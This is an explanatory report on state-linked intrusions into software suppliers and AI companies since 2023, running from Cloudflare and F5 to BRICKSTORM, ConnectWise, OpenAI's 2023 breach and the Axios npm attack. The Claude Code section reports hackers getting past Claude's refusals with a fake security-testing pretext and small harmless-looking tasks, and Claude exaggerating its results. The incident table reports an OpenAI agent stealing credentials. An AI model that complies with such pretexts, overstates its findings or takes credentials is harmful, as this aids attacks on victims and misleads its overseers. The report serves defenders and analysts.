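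HPE took more than a year to tell the individuals whose personal information the hackers might have seen. *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company* (Thomson, 2025), a lawyer's letter to the attorney general of Maryland, dates the first notices to January 29, 2025, and reports 33 affected Maryland residents. By then, HPE had replaced passwords, tokens and keys and tightened the rules for privileged logins. Unlike Microsoft, it also said it had contained the intrusion.

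## What have state hackers taken from other software and cloud suppliers since 2023?

Hackers attributed to states have stolen source code and details of unfixed flaws from F5, an American maker of networking products. Such hackers probably also took source code from Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other companies' websites. Google found that hackers linked to China had copied code and read email at technology and legal firms, going unnoticed for more than a year on average. In October 2026, hackers whom Microsoft links to the Chinese state used a credential belonging to ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, to log in to ConnectWise customers' Microsoft accounts.

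Only Cloudflare has fully explained how the intruders got in.

| Case | Way in | Time inside | What the intruders took | Who is blamed, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Credentials stolen from Okta | 10 days | Probably 76 code repositories | An unnamed state, by Cloudflare |
| F5, disclosed 2025 | Not public | Reportedly up to 12 months | Some source code, details of unfixed flaws, some customer data | An unnamed state, by F5; China, by unnamed sources |
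| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Mostly unknown | 393 days on average | Code, email and passwords | Groups linked to China, by Google |
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Attacks run largely by AI | Not public | Passwords and private data | A Chinese state-sponsored group, by Anthropic |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | Not public | About two days in customers' accounts | A credential that opened customers' accounts | A China-aligned group, by Microsoft |

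### Cloudflare: four forgotten credentials

In October 2023 hackers broke into Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, an Okta customer. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, all Cloudflare executives) acknowledges that the company meant to replace all of the exposed credentials but missed four out of thousands. Staff had wrongly believed these four were unused.

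One of the four credentials was a token that gave remote access to the server holding Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database. The second belonged to Smartsheet, a planning tool with administrator rights over the bug database. The third gave access to the source code repository, and the fourth gave access to a separate cloud environment that held no sensitive data.

The intruders began testing the credentials on November 14 and got into Cloudflare's wiki and bug database the next day. On November 16 they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep their access if Cloudflare closed the Smartsheet account. They came back on November 22, installed Sliver, a tool for controlling a computer remotely, and began accessing the source code.

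On Thanksgiving Day, November 23, the intruders added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators, which triggered an automatic alert that reached the security team two minutes later. The team closed the Smartsheet account within 35 minutes and the fake employee's account 48 minutes after that, but it did not remove Sliver until the following day. The last sign of the intruders came almost 19 hours after the alert.

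The hackers opened only 202 of Cloudflare's 194,100 wiki pages, 36 of its two million bug tickets and 120 of its 11,904 code repositories. They searched the wiki for terms such as "remote access", "secret" and "token", and read tickets about getting around multifactor authentication. They also read about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, from which they could have learned whether anyone was about to change the credentials they were using.

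The intruders packed 76 of the repositories into archives on the compromised server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the archives had left its network but treated them as stolen. Nearly all the repositories concerned logins, remote access, backups or the running of the company's global network. A few contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare replaced.

Prince and colleagues reported no evidence that the intruders had reached customers' data, the global network or Cloudflare's AI models. CrowdStrike, which Cloudflare hired to check its work, found nothing the company had missed. Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 credentials and restarted every machine in its global network. Because the intruders had tried and failed to get into a server at an unopened data center in São Paulo, Cloudflare also sent the equipment there back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong with it.

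Cloudflare's account is credible because it is specific and the company blames itself, but its attribution has much less support. Cloudflare believed the intruder was a "nation state attacker" after talking to colleagues in industry and government, but it published no evidence for this and named no country. The intruder's interest in the global network would suit a spy agency, though a criminal who wanted to sell access to Cloudflare might have run the same searches. Midnight Blizzard was reading HPE's email during the same ten days, but Cloudflare did not link its intruder to any known group.

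Cloudflare also argued that its source code mattered less than a traditional software company's, because its service runs on its own machines and it can fix a flaw for every customer at once. F5 was in a worse position because customers who run its software on their own systems have to install fixes themselves.

### F5: a list of unfixed flaws

F5's main product, BIG-IP, sits between the internet and an organization's applications, directing traffic and blocking some attacks. Companies and government departments run it on their own premises, so when F5 finds a flaw, each customer has to install the fix. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw may be able to exploit it.

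F5 learned on August 9, 2025, that intruders had stolen part of the BIG-IP source code, along with information about flaws it had not yet disclosed. The flaw records were probably the more serious loss, because they described mistakes F5's engineers had already found, which a thief with only the source code would have to search for. George Kurtz had warned about this kind of record after Operation Aurora.

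F5 did not tell the public until October 15. According to The Hacker News (2025), it delayed the announcement at the request of the US Department of Justice, which can hold back such notices on national security grounds. For those 67 days, the thieves knew about weaknesses in BIG-IP that its users did not. An earlier warning would also have alerted other hackers before the fixes were ready. F5 released updates for the high-severity flaws with the announcement.

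The same day, CISA issued an emergency directive that, according to Wiz, told federal agencies to update and harden their F5 systems immediately. A senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025).

F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or let an attacker run code remotely, and had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws in the stolen files. Customers had downloaded the new releases 24,000 times in the first week. Burger did not say how many systems still needed them, so the figure shows only that many customers had reacted.

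F5 found no evidence that the intruders had changed its code or build systems, and two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed this conclusion and agreed. The worst possibility was that the intruders had tampered with BIG-IP itself, as the SVR had with SolarWinds' Orion. According to Security Affairs' *A sophisticated nation-state actor breached F5 systems, stealing BIG-IP source code*, F5 also said it had no evidence that the intruders had reached the code of NGINX, its widely used web server software.

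The intruders took files about a small percentage of customers. Most were internal notes on troubleshooting and requests for new features, but some described how customers had set up their systems. Those details would help an attacker choose which flaw to try on each customer.

F5 has not explained how the intruders got in, beyond Burger's admission that its controls were "strong in some places and not in others". It called their access "long-term" but gave no start date. The security company Hive Pro (2025), citing reports, said the access lasted up to 12 months.

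F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" but named no country. The accusation against China comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack* (2025) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Some later accounts stated the claim more firmly. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that the intrusion "has been attributed to a China-based espionage group", though Hive Pro suspected a Chinese group, UNC5221, with only low confidence. China is a plausible culprit, mainly because UNC5221 was stealing the same sort of material from other technology firms at the time.

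### BRICKSTORM: more than a year inside

Three weeks before F5's announcement, Google published a report on a back door called BRICKSTORM. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit had been investigating since March 2025. The victims, which Google did not name, included technology companies, law firms, online software providers, and firms that handle office work for others.

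The intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average. They avoided detection mainly by operating from appliances, such as firewalls and the servers that manage virtual machines. Security teams often leave appliances out of their inventories, and most cannot run the software used to detect intruders on ordinary computers.

Many companies run dozens of virtual machines (simulated computers) on one physical server and control them with a program called vCenter. In one technique, the intruders used vCenter to copy the virtual machine that held a company's passwords. They never switched the copy on, so the security software inside it never started. They could then open the copy's disk like any other file, take the passwords and delete the copy. In a log that Google published, the operation took 28 minutes.

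They used those passwords to log in to the victims' internal code stores and download repositories as ZIP files. They read email through applications that had permission to open any mailbox. One such permission was the "full_access_as_app" role, which Midnight Blizzard had given itself at Microsoft. In some cases they targeted the mailboxes of developers and system administrators.

Yoder and colleagues gave two reasons why intruders would target suppliers. Stolen data could help them develop zero-days, and a supplier's systems could lead them to its customers. *BRICKSTORM*, a summary by Larsen, one of the Google researchers, added ordinary espionage and the theft of intellectual property to the likely aims. One intrusion into a software company could serve all of these aims, so it is difficult to tell from the stolen data alone which one the intruders were pursuing.

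Google could rarely determine how the hackers had got in, because most victims had deleted the relevant logs before the investigation. In at least one case, the hackers used a zero-day. Some intrusions may also have started before the first surviving trace, in which case 393 days is an underestimate.

The intruders were also hard to remove. At one company, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay dormant until a date months away. They had evidently been watching the investigators, who might have finished before the malware became active.

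Google attributed the activity to UNC5221 and related groups that it suspects of links to China. Bloomberg Law's *‘Most Prevalent’ Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025) quoted Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, as calling UNC5221 "the most prevalent adversary in the US" in recent years. Some of the people whose email the intruders read worked on matters of economic or intelligence interest to China, and the intruders copied virtual machines mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Chinese time. This is fairly good evidence for a Chinese group, but it does not identify an agency. Others have equated UNC5221 with the Chinese actor Silk Typhoon, but Google does not consider them the same group.

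### The Claude Code campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, to attack about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into other organizations this way but did not break into Anthropic itself.

Claude was supposed to refuse such work, so the hackers told it that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its clients' defenses, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Human operators picked the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. The operators stepped in mainly to approve important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

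Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. It said the attacks had succeeded in a small number of cases, and the Wall Street Journal reported up to four. Anthropic's full report listed major technology corporations among the confirmed victims but did not name them, and none has been publicly identified.

Outside experts doubted the evidence. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could check against their own logs. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said thousands of requests, often several per second.

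The share of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it measured the work. Counting commands would inflate the AI's share, since one human decision may set off hundreds of them. Anthropic did acknowledge that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work.

Later events have supported Beaumont's complaint more than Tentler's. Anthropic published technical traces when it reported Midnight Blizzard's misuse of Claude in 2026, which suggests that it could have published more the first time. Meanwhile, later attacks have made it much easier to believe that AI agents can carry out most of an attack. The attribution to the Chinese state still depends on Anthropic's word, because the company expressed high confidence without showing why.

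Anthropic could see this campaign because the hackers were using its service. When hackers run a model themselves, no AI provider can observe them this way. In September 2026, Google reported that groups linked to China were installing AI models on the cloud networks they had broken into, which makes their activity harder to detect, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026).

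### ConnectWise: one credential for many customers

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the kind of company that the Cloud Hopper attackers went through to reach its clients. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software.

If Maria's employer signs up for such a service, the backup program, like the calendar tool in the earlier example, gets permission to read everyone's mail. It can also change mail and files in order to restore them. But the supplier keeps the program's credential, so a thief who steals it needs nothing from Maria's employer and can also use it at every other company that has signed up.

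On October 15, 2026, an intruder used a stolen ConnectWise backup credential to enter customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress saw the intruder move from one customer to the next every few seconds, apparently with a script and a list. Huntress could tell the intruder's logins from real ones because they came from a rented server, while the backup program normally connected from inside Microsoft's cloud.

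ConnectWise detected the breach on October 16 and shut the service down the next day. The shutdown lasted until October 28 and affected more than 2,300 of the providers ConnectWise supplies.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The hackers used Artex, a free program that directs AI agents through an attack from the first scan to the theft of data. A Chinese engineer had released it that summer for testing defenses.

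Nobody has published a firm count of the victims:

| What was counted | Number of customer tenants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants the hackers tried to enter | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Tenants with login activity from the hackers' servers | More than 1,000 | Huntress |
| Tenants where the login appeared to succeed | More than 300 | Huntress |

Even the last figure may overstate the number of break-ins. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) reports a warning from Huntress that in some of the 300 cases the backup program was not installed, so a successful login gave access to nothing. But in several tenants, Microsoft found that the AI agents had added their own credentials and changed who held powerful roles. Those changes can still give the hackers access after ConnectWise has replaced its credential. Neither company has said whether the hackers copied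 any customer's data.

How they got the credential is also unclear. ConnectWise at first said it had seen "no successful threat activity" in its own environments (McCallion, 2026, *ConnectWise breach*). That is hard to reconcile with Huntress's finding that credentials of this type are stored in the supplier's own Microsoft tenant and that nothing a customer did could have produced one. ConnectWise's technology chief, David Raissipour, later told Kovar (2026, *ConnectWise CTO*) that a couple of accounts in its test environment had lacked a second login check. Midnight Blizzard had entered Microsoft through an account of this kind, but the ConnectWise accounts may have had nothing to do with the theft.

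Storm-0940 got into customers' accounts only once it had a supplier's credential, and a much slower attacker with that credential would have succeeded too. Microsoft said the hackers had reached the 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute", a speed that made headlines. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) gives the same figure as the peak of a separate attack in the four days before, when the group tried to guess passwords at eight organizations. That attack failed after more than 151,000 wrong guesses on 327 accounts, or about 460 per account, a far less patient approach than the password spraying that got Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft.

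Microsoft acknowledged that Artex uses no new techniques (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*). Artex also does not try to hide by default, and its bursts of traffic are easy to recognize. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops hacking tools for the government, said that Artex's users were "trading off on stealth" (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for a year and took source code. Storm-0940 lost access to the backup service within about two days, but by then it had been able to plant back doors in customers' accounts.

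The use of Artex is weak evidence of who was responsible, since groups in several regions have adopted it. Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to the earlier password guessing because both used the same servers. Microsoft's claim that Storm-0940 serves the Chinese state is harder to assess, and "aligned" is a weaker word than "directed".

### Other intrusions in 2026

CrowdStrike reported a second Artex campaign, which began on October 17, 2026. It blamed Vapor Panda, a group it links to the Chinese state, for attacks on more than 200 organizations, including semiconductor companies, in 14 countries. CrowdStrike had confirmed at least nine compromises across all industries, according to Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026), so the targeted semiconductor companies were not necessarily breached.

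North Korean hackers have targeted software developers through npm, a public library from which programmers download ready-made code. In June 2026 Microsoft said that a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet had tampered with the npm packages of Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. The malware ran when a developer installed an affected package. Attackers also tampered with Axios, a far more widely used npm package.

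## Who was behind the 2023 breach of OpenAI?

OpenAI's executives believed the hacker who entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. That is still the best guess, but OpenAI has never published evidence for it and did not inform the FBI. No government, company or leaked document has attributed the breach to a state, so it does not count as a state-attributed intrusion.

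The breach added to a debate about whether foreign states have already infiltrated the leading AI developers. Several people have claimed that they have, but none has publicly documented a specific break-in.

### What the hacker took

The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. The fullest reprint of its article, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), cites two anonymous people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI.

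OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not consider the breach a threat to national security and did not report it to law enforcement.

OpenAI effectively confirmed the breach when a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company had "addressed" the incident and shared it with its board. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) still described the breach as unconfirmed. Some copies of the Times article, such as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), omit that part of Bourgeois's statement.

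Stealing internal discussions can be serious even if no model is stolen, because a valuable training method can be short enough to explain in a conversation. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed current and former researchers at leading labs for *America's Superintelligence Project*. The researchers generally believed that a single insight could sometimes make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. In the report's hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to train with openly published methods would cost a thief $1 billion.

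Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the forum contained anything so valuable. ITPro wrote that the hacker was not believed to have obtained any algorithms, but did not say who believed this.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo the year before about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign states from stealing model weights or important training methods. He shared the memo with colleagues and a few of the company's leaders. A few weeks later, he said, there was a "major security incident", and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members.

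The dates of this incident do not fit the forum breach, though the Times took them to be the same event. OpenAI says it told its board about the forum breach before Aschenbrenner joined. He was an early member of the superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023, three months after it told its staff about the breach. He could hardly have written an internal memo a few weeks before the breach, which happened early that year.

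Aschenbrenner may have confused the order of events, or he may have meant a second incident that OpenAI has never disclosed. Patel's transcript once linked his words to an outside page. A correction now notes that the page described something else, but it does not identify the incident he meant.

Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's human resources department gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board and told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information.

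According to Aschenbrenner, the supposed leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already said this publicly. He also said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not already been warned over the security memo.

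OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on this account for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security.

Aschenbrenner's version is much more detailed than OpenAI's. He turned down equity worth almost a million dollars rather than sign the accompanying agreement, which suggests that he cared about being free to speak. But he was explaining his own dismissal, and he admitted that he had not always been diplomatic. Neither side has published the documents that could settle the matter. His dismissal does not help identify the hacker.

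### How strong is the case for a private hacker?

The only public evidence that the hacker was not working for a foreign spy agency is two anonymous people's accounts of what OpenAI's executives believed. OpenAI has not named the hacker, published any technical traces or explained how it reached its conclusion. The executives may have had good evidence, for example if the hacker had contacted the company. But the conclusion was also convenient, because keeping quiet about a breach by a foreign spy agency would have been much harder to justify.

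"No known ties" to a government is also a weaker claim than "no ties". A company that traced a break-in to Karim Baratov, the FSB's hacker for hire in the Yahoo case, might have seen only a petty criminal. Even a hacker with no government ties could have sold OpenAI's secrets to a government afterward, so the executives could not rule out a threat to national security without knowing where the material went.

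The FBI could have tested the executives' belief by using court orders to obtain records of the email accounts, rented servers and payments the hacker used. It could also have compared the hacker's traces with other cases and asked the intelligence agencies whether they recognized them. Evidence from a rented server had already helped investigators in the Storm-0558 case. An investigation might have failed, but it might also have led to charges against a named person, which would have supported the executives' view far better than anything now public.

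After the breach, some OpenAI employees worried that if a private individual could get in, so could China, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later made a similar argument about the chipmaker Nvidia. He told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that criminal gangs had reached Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were "far more capable."

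A spy agency has more people, money and zero-days than a lone hacker, so it could probably have entered OpenAI's forum too. But the breach is not evidence that one did, because the private hacker's success would have looked the same whether or not Chinese spies were also in the network.

### Are foreign states already inside the labs?

In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that his "own assumption" was that American AI labs were "fully penetrated", and that China was downloading their research and code every night. He suggested that spies could bribe cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. Hetzner (2024) explains in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* that Andreessen was quarreling with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended the company's growing secrecy. The assumption supported Andreessen's side of the argument,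 because secrecy achieves little if China already has the secrets. He also wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized", then clarified that he did not want this, so it is unclear how literally he meant the rest.

Aschenbrenner quoted Andreessen in Situational Awareness, his June 2024 essay series, but he himself predicted that the labs would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. This implies that China did not yet have everything. He thought the Chinese leadership had probably not grasped the importance of AGI, and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts to steal it.

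Most of his evidence was about how easy a theft would be. He wrote that thousands of people knew the labs' most important secrets, that the labs did almost no background checks, and that researchers gossiped at parties in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, had rated its own security at level zero on a scale from zero to four. His closest example of an actual theft was the case of a Google engineer whom American prosecutors had charged with stealing AI code. The engineer had copied the code into a note-taking program and exported it as a PDF, which an employee could do without hacking.

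Aschenbrenner's two years ended in June 2026, but his prediction is hard to check because a Chinese lab that uses the same method as an American one may have stolen it, read about it or invented it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published three techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, together made its training more than ten times as efficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American labs. A company that can innovate at that level has less need for stolen secrets, though it might still want them.

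### Gladstone AI's unnamed sources

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers behind *America's Superintelligence Project*, run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. They wrote in April 2025 that all the leading American labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". They had interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former hackers for governments. Their evidence was of several kinds:

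- A former defense official with long experience of counterintelligence judged that China had "almost certainly" penetrated the labs.
- A former senior intelligence official said that China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it available to university students.
- Lab insiders had told the brothers in an earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights.
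- A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model and copy it unnoticed. The researcher said they had gone unfixed for months.

The second and third items would be serious if true, because they describe actual thefts. But the report does not say which research or models the thieves took, when they took them, or how the sources knew. The official may have drawn on secret intelligence or inferred the judgment from China's abilities and the labs' weak defenses. Another of the brothers' sources, also a former OpenAI researcher, said the company's leaders knew that China had "probably" penetrated it, but called this a guess and claimed no direct knowledge of what the leaders thought.

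The security flaws show only that a theft was possible. The brothers argued that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too. This inference is weak, because a researcher who worries about security may tell sympathetic consultants things a foreign spy would have trouble learning.

Harris and Harris also cited public cases, including the Google engineer, Storm-0558's theft of the Microsoft key, and phishing emails that suspected Chinese hackers sent to OpenAI's staff. Storm-0558 used the key to read email, and Fortune (2024) described the phishing as an attempt. None of these cases shows that a state broke into an AI lab's network.

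The report then recommends assuming that the Chinese government already knows every American lab's training secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies. The brothers acknowledge in a footnote that they had "no specific information" about which companies these were. The assumption is sensible for designing a lab's defenses, because unnecessary precautions do less harm than ignoring a real spy, but it should not count as a finding that a spy exists.

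"Penetrated" can also refer either to employees who pass on secrets or to hackers in the network, and protections against one may do little against the other. Much of the report concerns employees whom China might pressure through relatives at home, and it stresses how many of the labs' researchers are Chinese nationals, though their nationality is not evidence that any of them is a spy.

Later claims have the same ambiguity. In October 2026 the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was 90% sure that there were Chinese spies in OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure gives Coxon's confidence but not the evidence behind it. The same month, the conservative commentator Sexton (2026) wrote in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* that OpenAI had uncovered a spy at its office. If true, this supports the fear of insiders but does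 not show that a state had hacked the company.

Former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). This is more cautious and easier to believe than the claim that China has penetrated every lab, because spies can target a lab for years without getting in.

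### How have the labs answered?

OpenAI told Perrigo that it was not clear what the Gladstone report's claims about its security flaws referred to, but that they "appear outdated". It added that a board committee oversaw a rigorous security program. This response answers the complaint about old flaws but does not address whether any state had gained access to OpenAI's systems. The company may not know, just as the BRICKSTORM victims did not know for a long time that they had been breached.

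Amodei came closer to agreeing with the critics. In March 2025 he said that some training secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reported this as an assumption that some thefts had already succeeded, which is stronger than what he said. As the head of a lab, Amodei would probably hear about a known intrusion there, but he did not describe one, and he was also asking for government help.

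OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that both OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring from American intelligence agencies. These hires suggest that the labs take the threat seriously, but they don't show that either lab has found a spy, because a prudent company would make them anyway.

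## Which attacks on AI developers have been attributed to states?

Two attacks on OpenAI have been linked to hackers who may work for a foreign state. In 2024, a suspected Chinese group sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, which the company says it blocked. In March 2026, malware that Google and Microsoft blamed on North Korean hackers ran inside the process OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications. OpenAI was probably not the specific target of that attack, and the malware probably took nothing of value from the company.

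State hackers have also broken into Google and Microsoft, which develop AI. Public accounts of those intrusions do not mention stolen AI technology. No government or company has attributed the 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum to a state. The hackers who used Claude Code did not break into Anthropic.

The cases below include two that nobody should count as state attacks on present evidence:

| Case | What happened | Who is blamed, and by whom |
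|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Phishing emails to OpenAI staff | A suspected China-based group, by OpenAI |
| TA419, 2026 | Emails to policy experts, one of them in the name of an Anthropic employee | A China-aligned group, by the security firm Proofpoint |
| Axios, March 2026 | Malware ran in OpenAI's signing process | A North Korean group, by Google and Microsoft |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Malware on two OpenAI employees' devices stole some credentials | OpenAI named no culprit |
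| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An AI agent stole credentials and reached internal datasets | OpenAI's own models, by OpenAI |

### Phishing emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 a source that OpenAI considered credible warned the company that hackers were emailing malware to some of its employees, at both work and personal addresses. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut inside would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st in the background. SugarGh0st lets hackers run commands on a computer, take screenshots and copy files.

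OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its defenses had stopped the emails before they reached the work accounts. It described all the attempts as failures but did not explain what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally cover.

OpenAI called SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on its source's assessment. It also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. Their users had asked about software flaws, themes that would interest government employees, and attachment names that email filters would not block. These requests fit espionage better than ordinary crime, but they do not show which country the hackers worked for. Researchers had previously seen SweetSpecter target political organizations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. OpenAI believed it was the first American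 AI company publicly identified as a target of the group.

The case only loosely fits the definition of a state-attributed intrusion, because the hackers are not known to have got in and OpenAI did not accuse the Chinese government of sending them. Their goal is also unclear. They could have used SugarGh0st to steal research or to learn how OpenAI finds and bans hackers who use ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's name as bait

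In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email that appeared to come from a senior Anthropic employee. The sender used the subject line to ask for feedback on the military use of Claude (Stan, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, 2026). Proofpoint attributed the email to a group it calls TA419 (*Hallucinating Credibility*, 2026).

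Starting in July, the group sent messages posing as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited experts to join an AI policy committee that did not exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls.

*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) explains how the group got around login codes. The hackers first sent a harmless message, and only people who replied received a link. The link led to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. If a target entered their password and then the phone code Microsoft requested, the page would pass each to Microsoft's real login server. Microsoft would then issue a genuine authentication token, which the hackers would keep. The page automatically ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the token would last longer. Proofpoint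 recommended passkeys, a login method that works only on the genuine site.

TA419 targeted fewer than ten people in this way. Proofpoint inferred from this that the group was interested in how the United States makes AI policy, not in stealing technology. Reuters's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a secondhand account, reports that analysts had not confirmed any successful break-in.

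Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. Specialists in export controls are an obvious target for Chinese intelligence, since those controls are largely aimed at China. But this was the first public report on TA419, so other firms had had little chance to test the attribution. Anthropic's only known connection to the attack was that the hackers used its name.

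### How hackers poisoned the Axios library

Axios, which is unrelated to the news site of the same name, is a free code library that lets programs send requests over the web. Microsoft (2026) put its downloads at more than 70 million a week. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) gave a figure of over 100 million for the main version alone.

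The attackers got in by deceiving its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, whose account of the attack Solar Designer (2026) reposted to a security mailing list. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers then invited him to a workspace on Slack, a business chat service. It had the company's branding, channels where people shared LinkedIn posts, and what Saayman later presumed were fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source programmers.

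Saayman then joined a video meeting on Microsoft Teams, which several people seemed to attend. He saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which gave the hackers control of his computer. They could then publish new versions of Axios on npm, the public code library.

On March 30, 2026, the hackers published a harmless version of a package called plain-crypto-js to give it a clean history. Shortly after midnight UTC, they released a version of Axios that required a malicious update of this package. They did not change Axios's own code, so programs that used it would keep working normally. But npm can run a package's setup script as soon as the package is installed. The malicious update's script downloaded a back door for Windows, Mac or Linux, then deleted itself and replaced the file that had launched it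 with a clean one.

Outsiders noticed the attack within about 40 minutes and posted warnings on the project's page, but the hackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another Axios programmer drew attention to the deleted warnings and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first became available.

### What could the malware reach at OpenAI?

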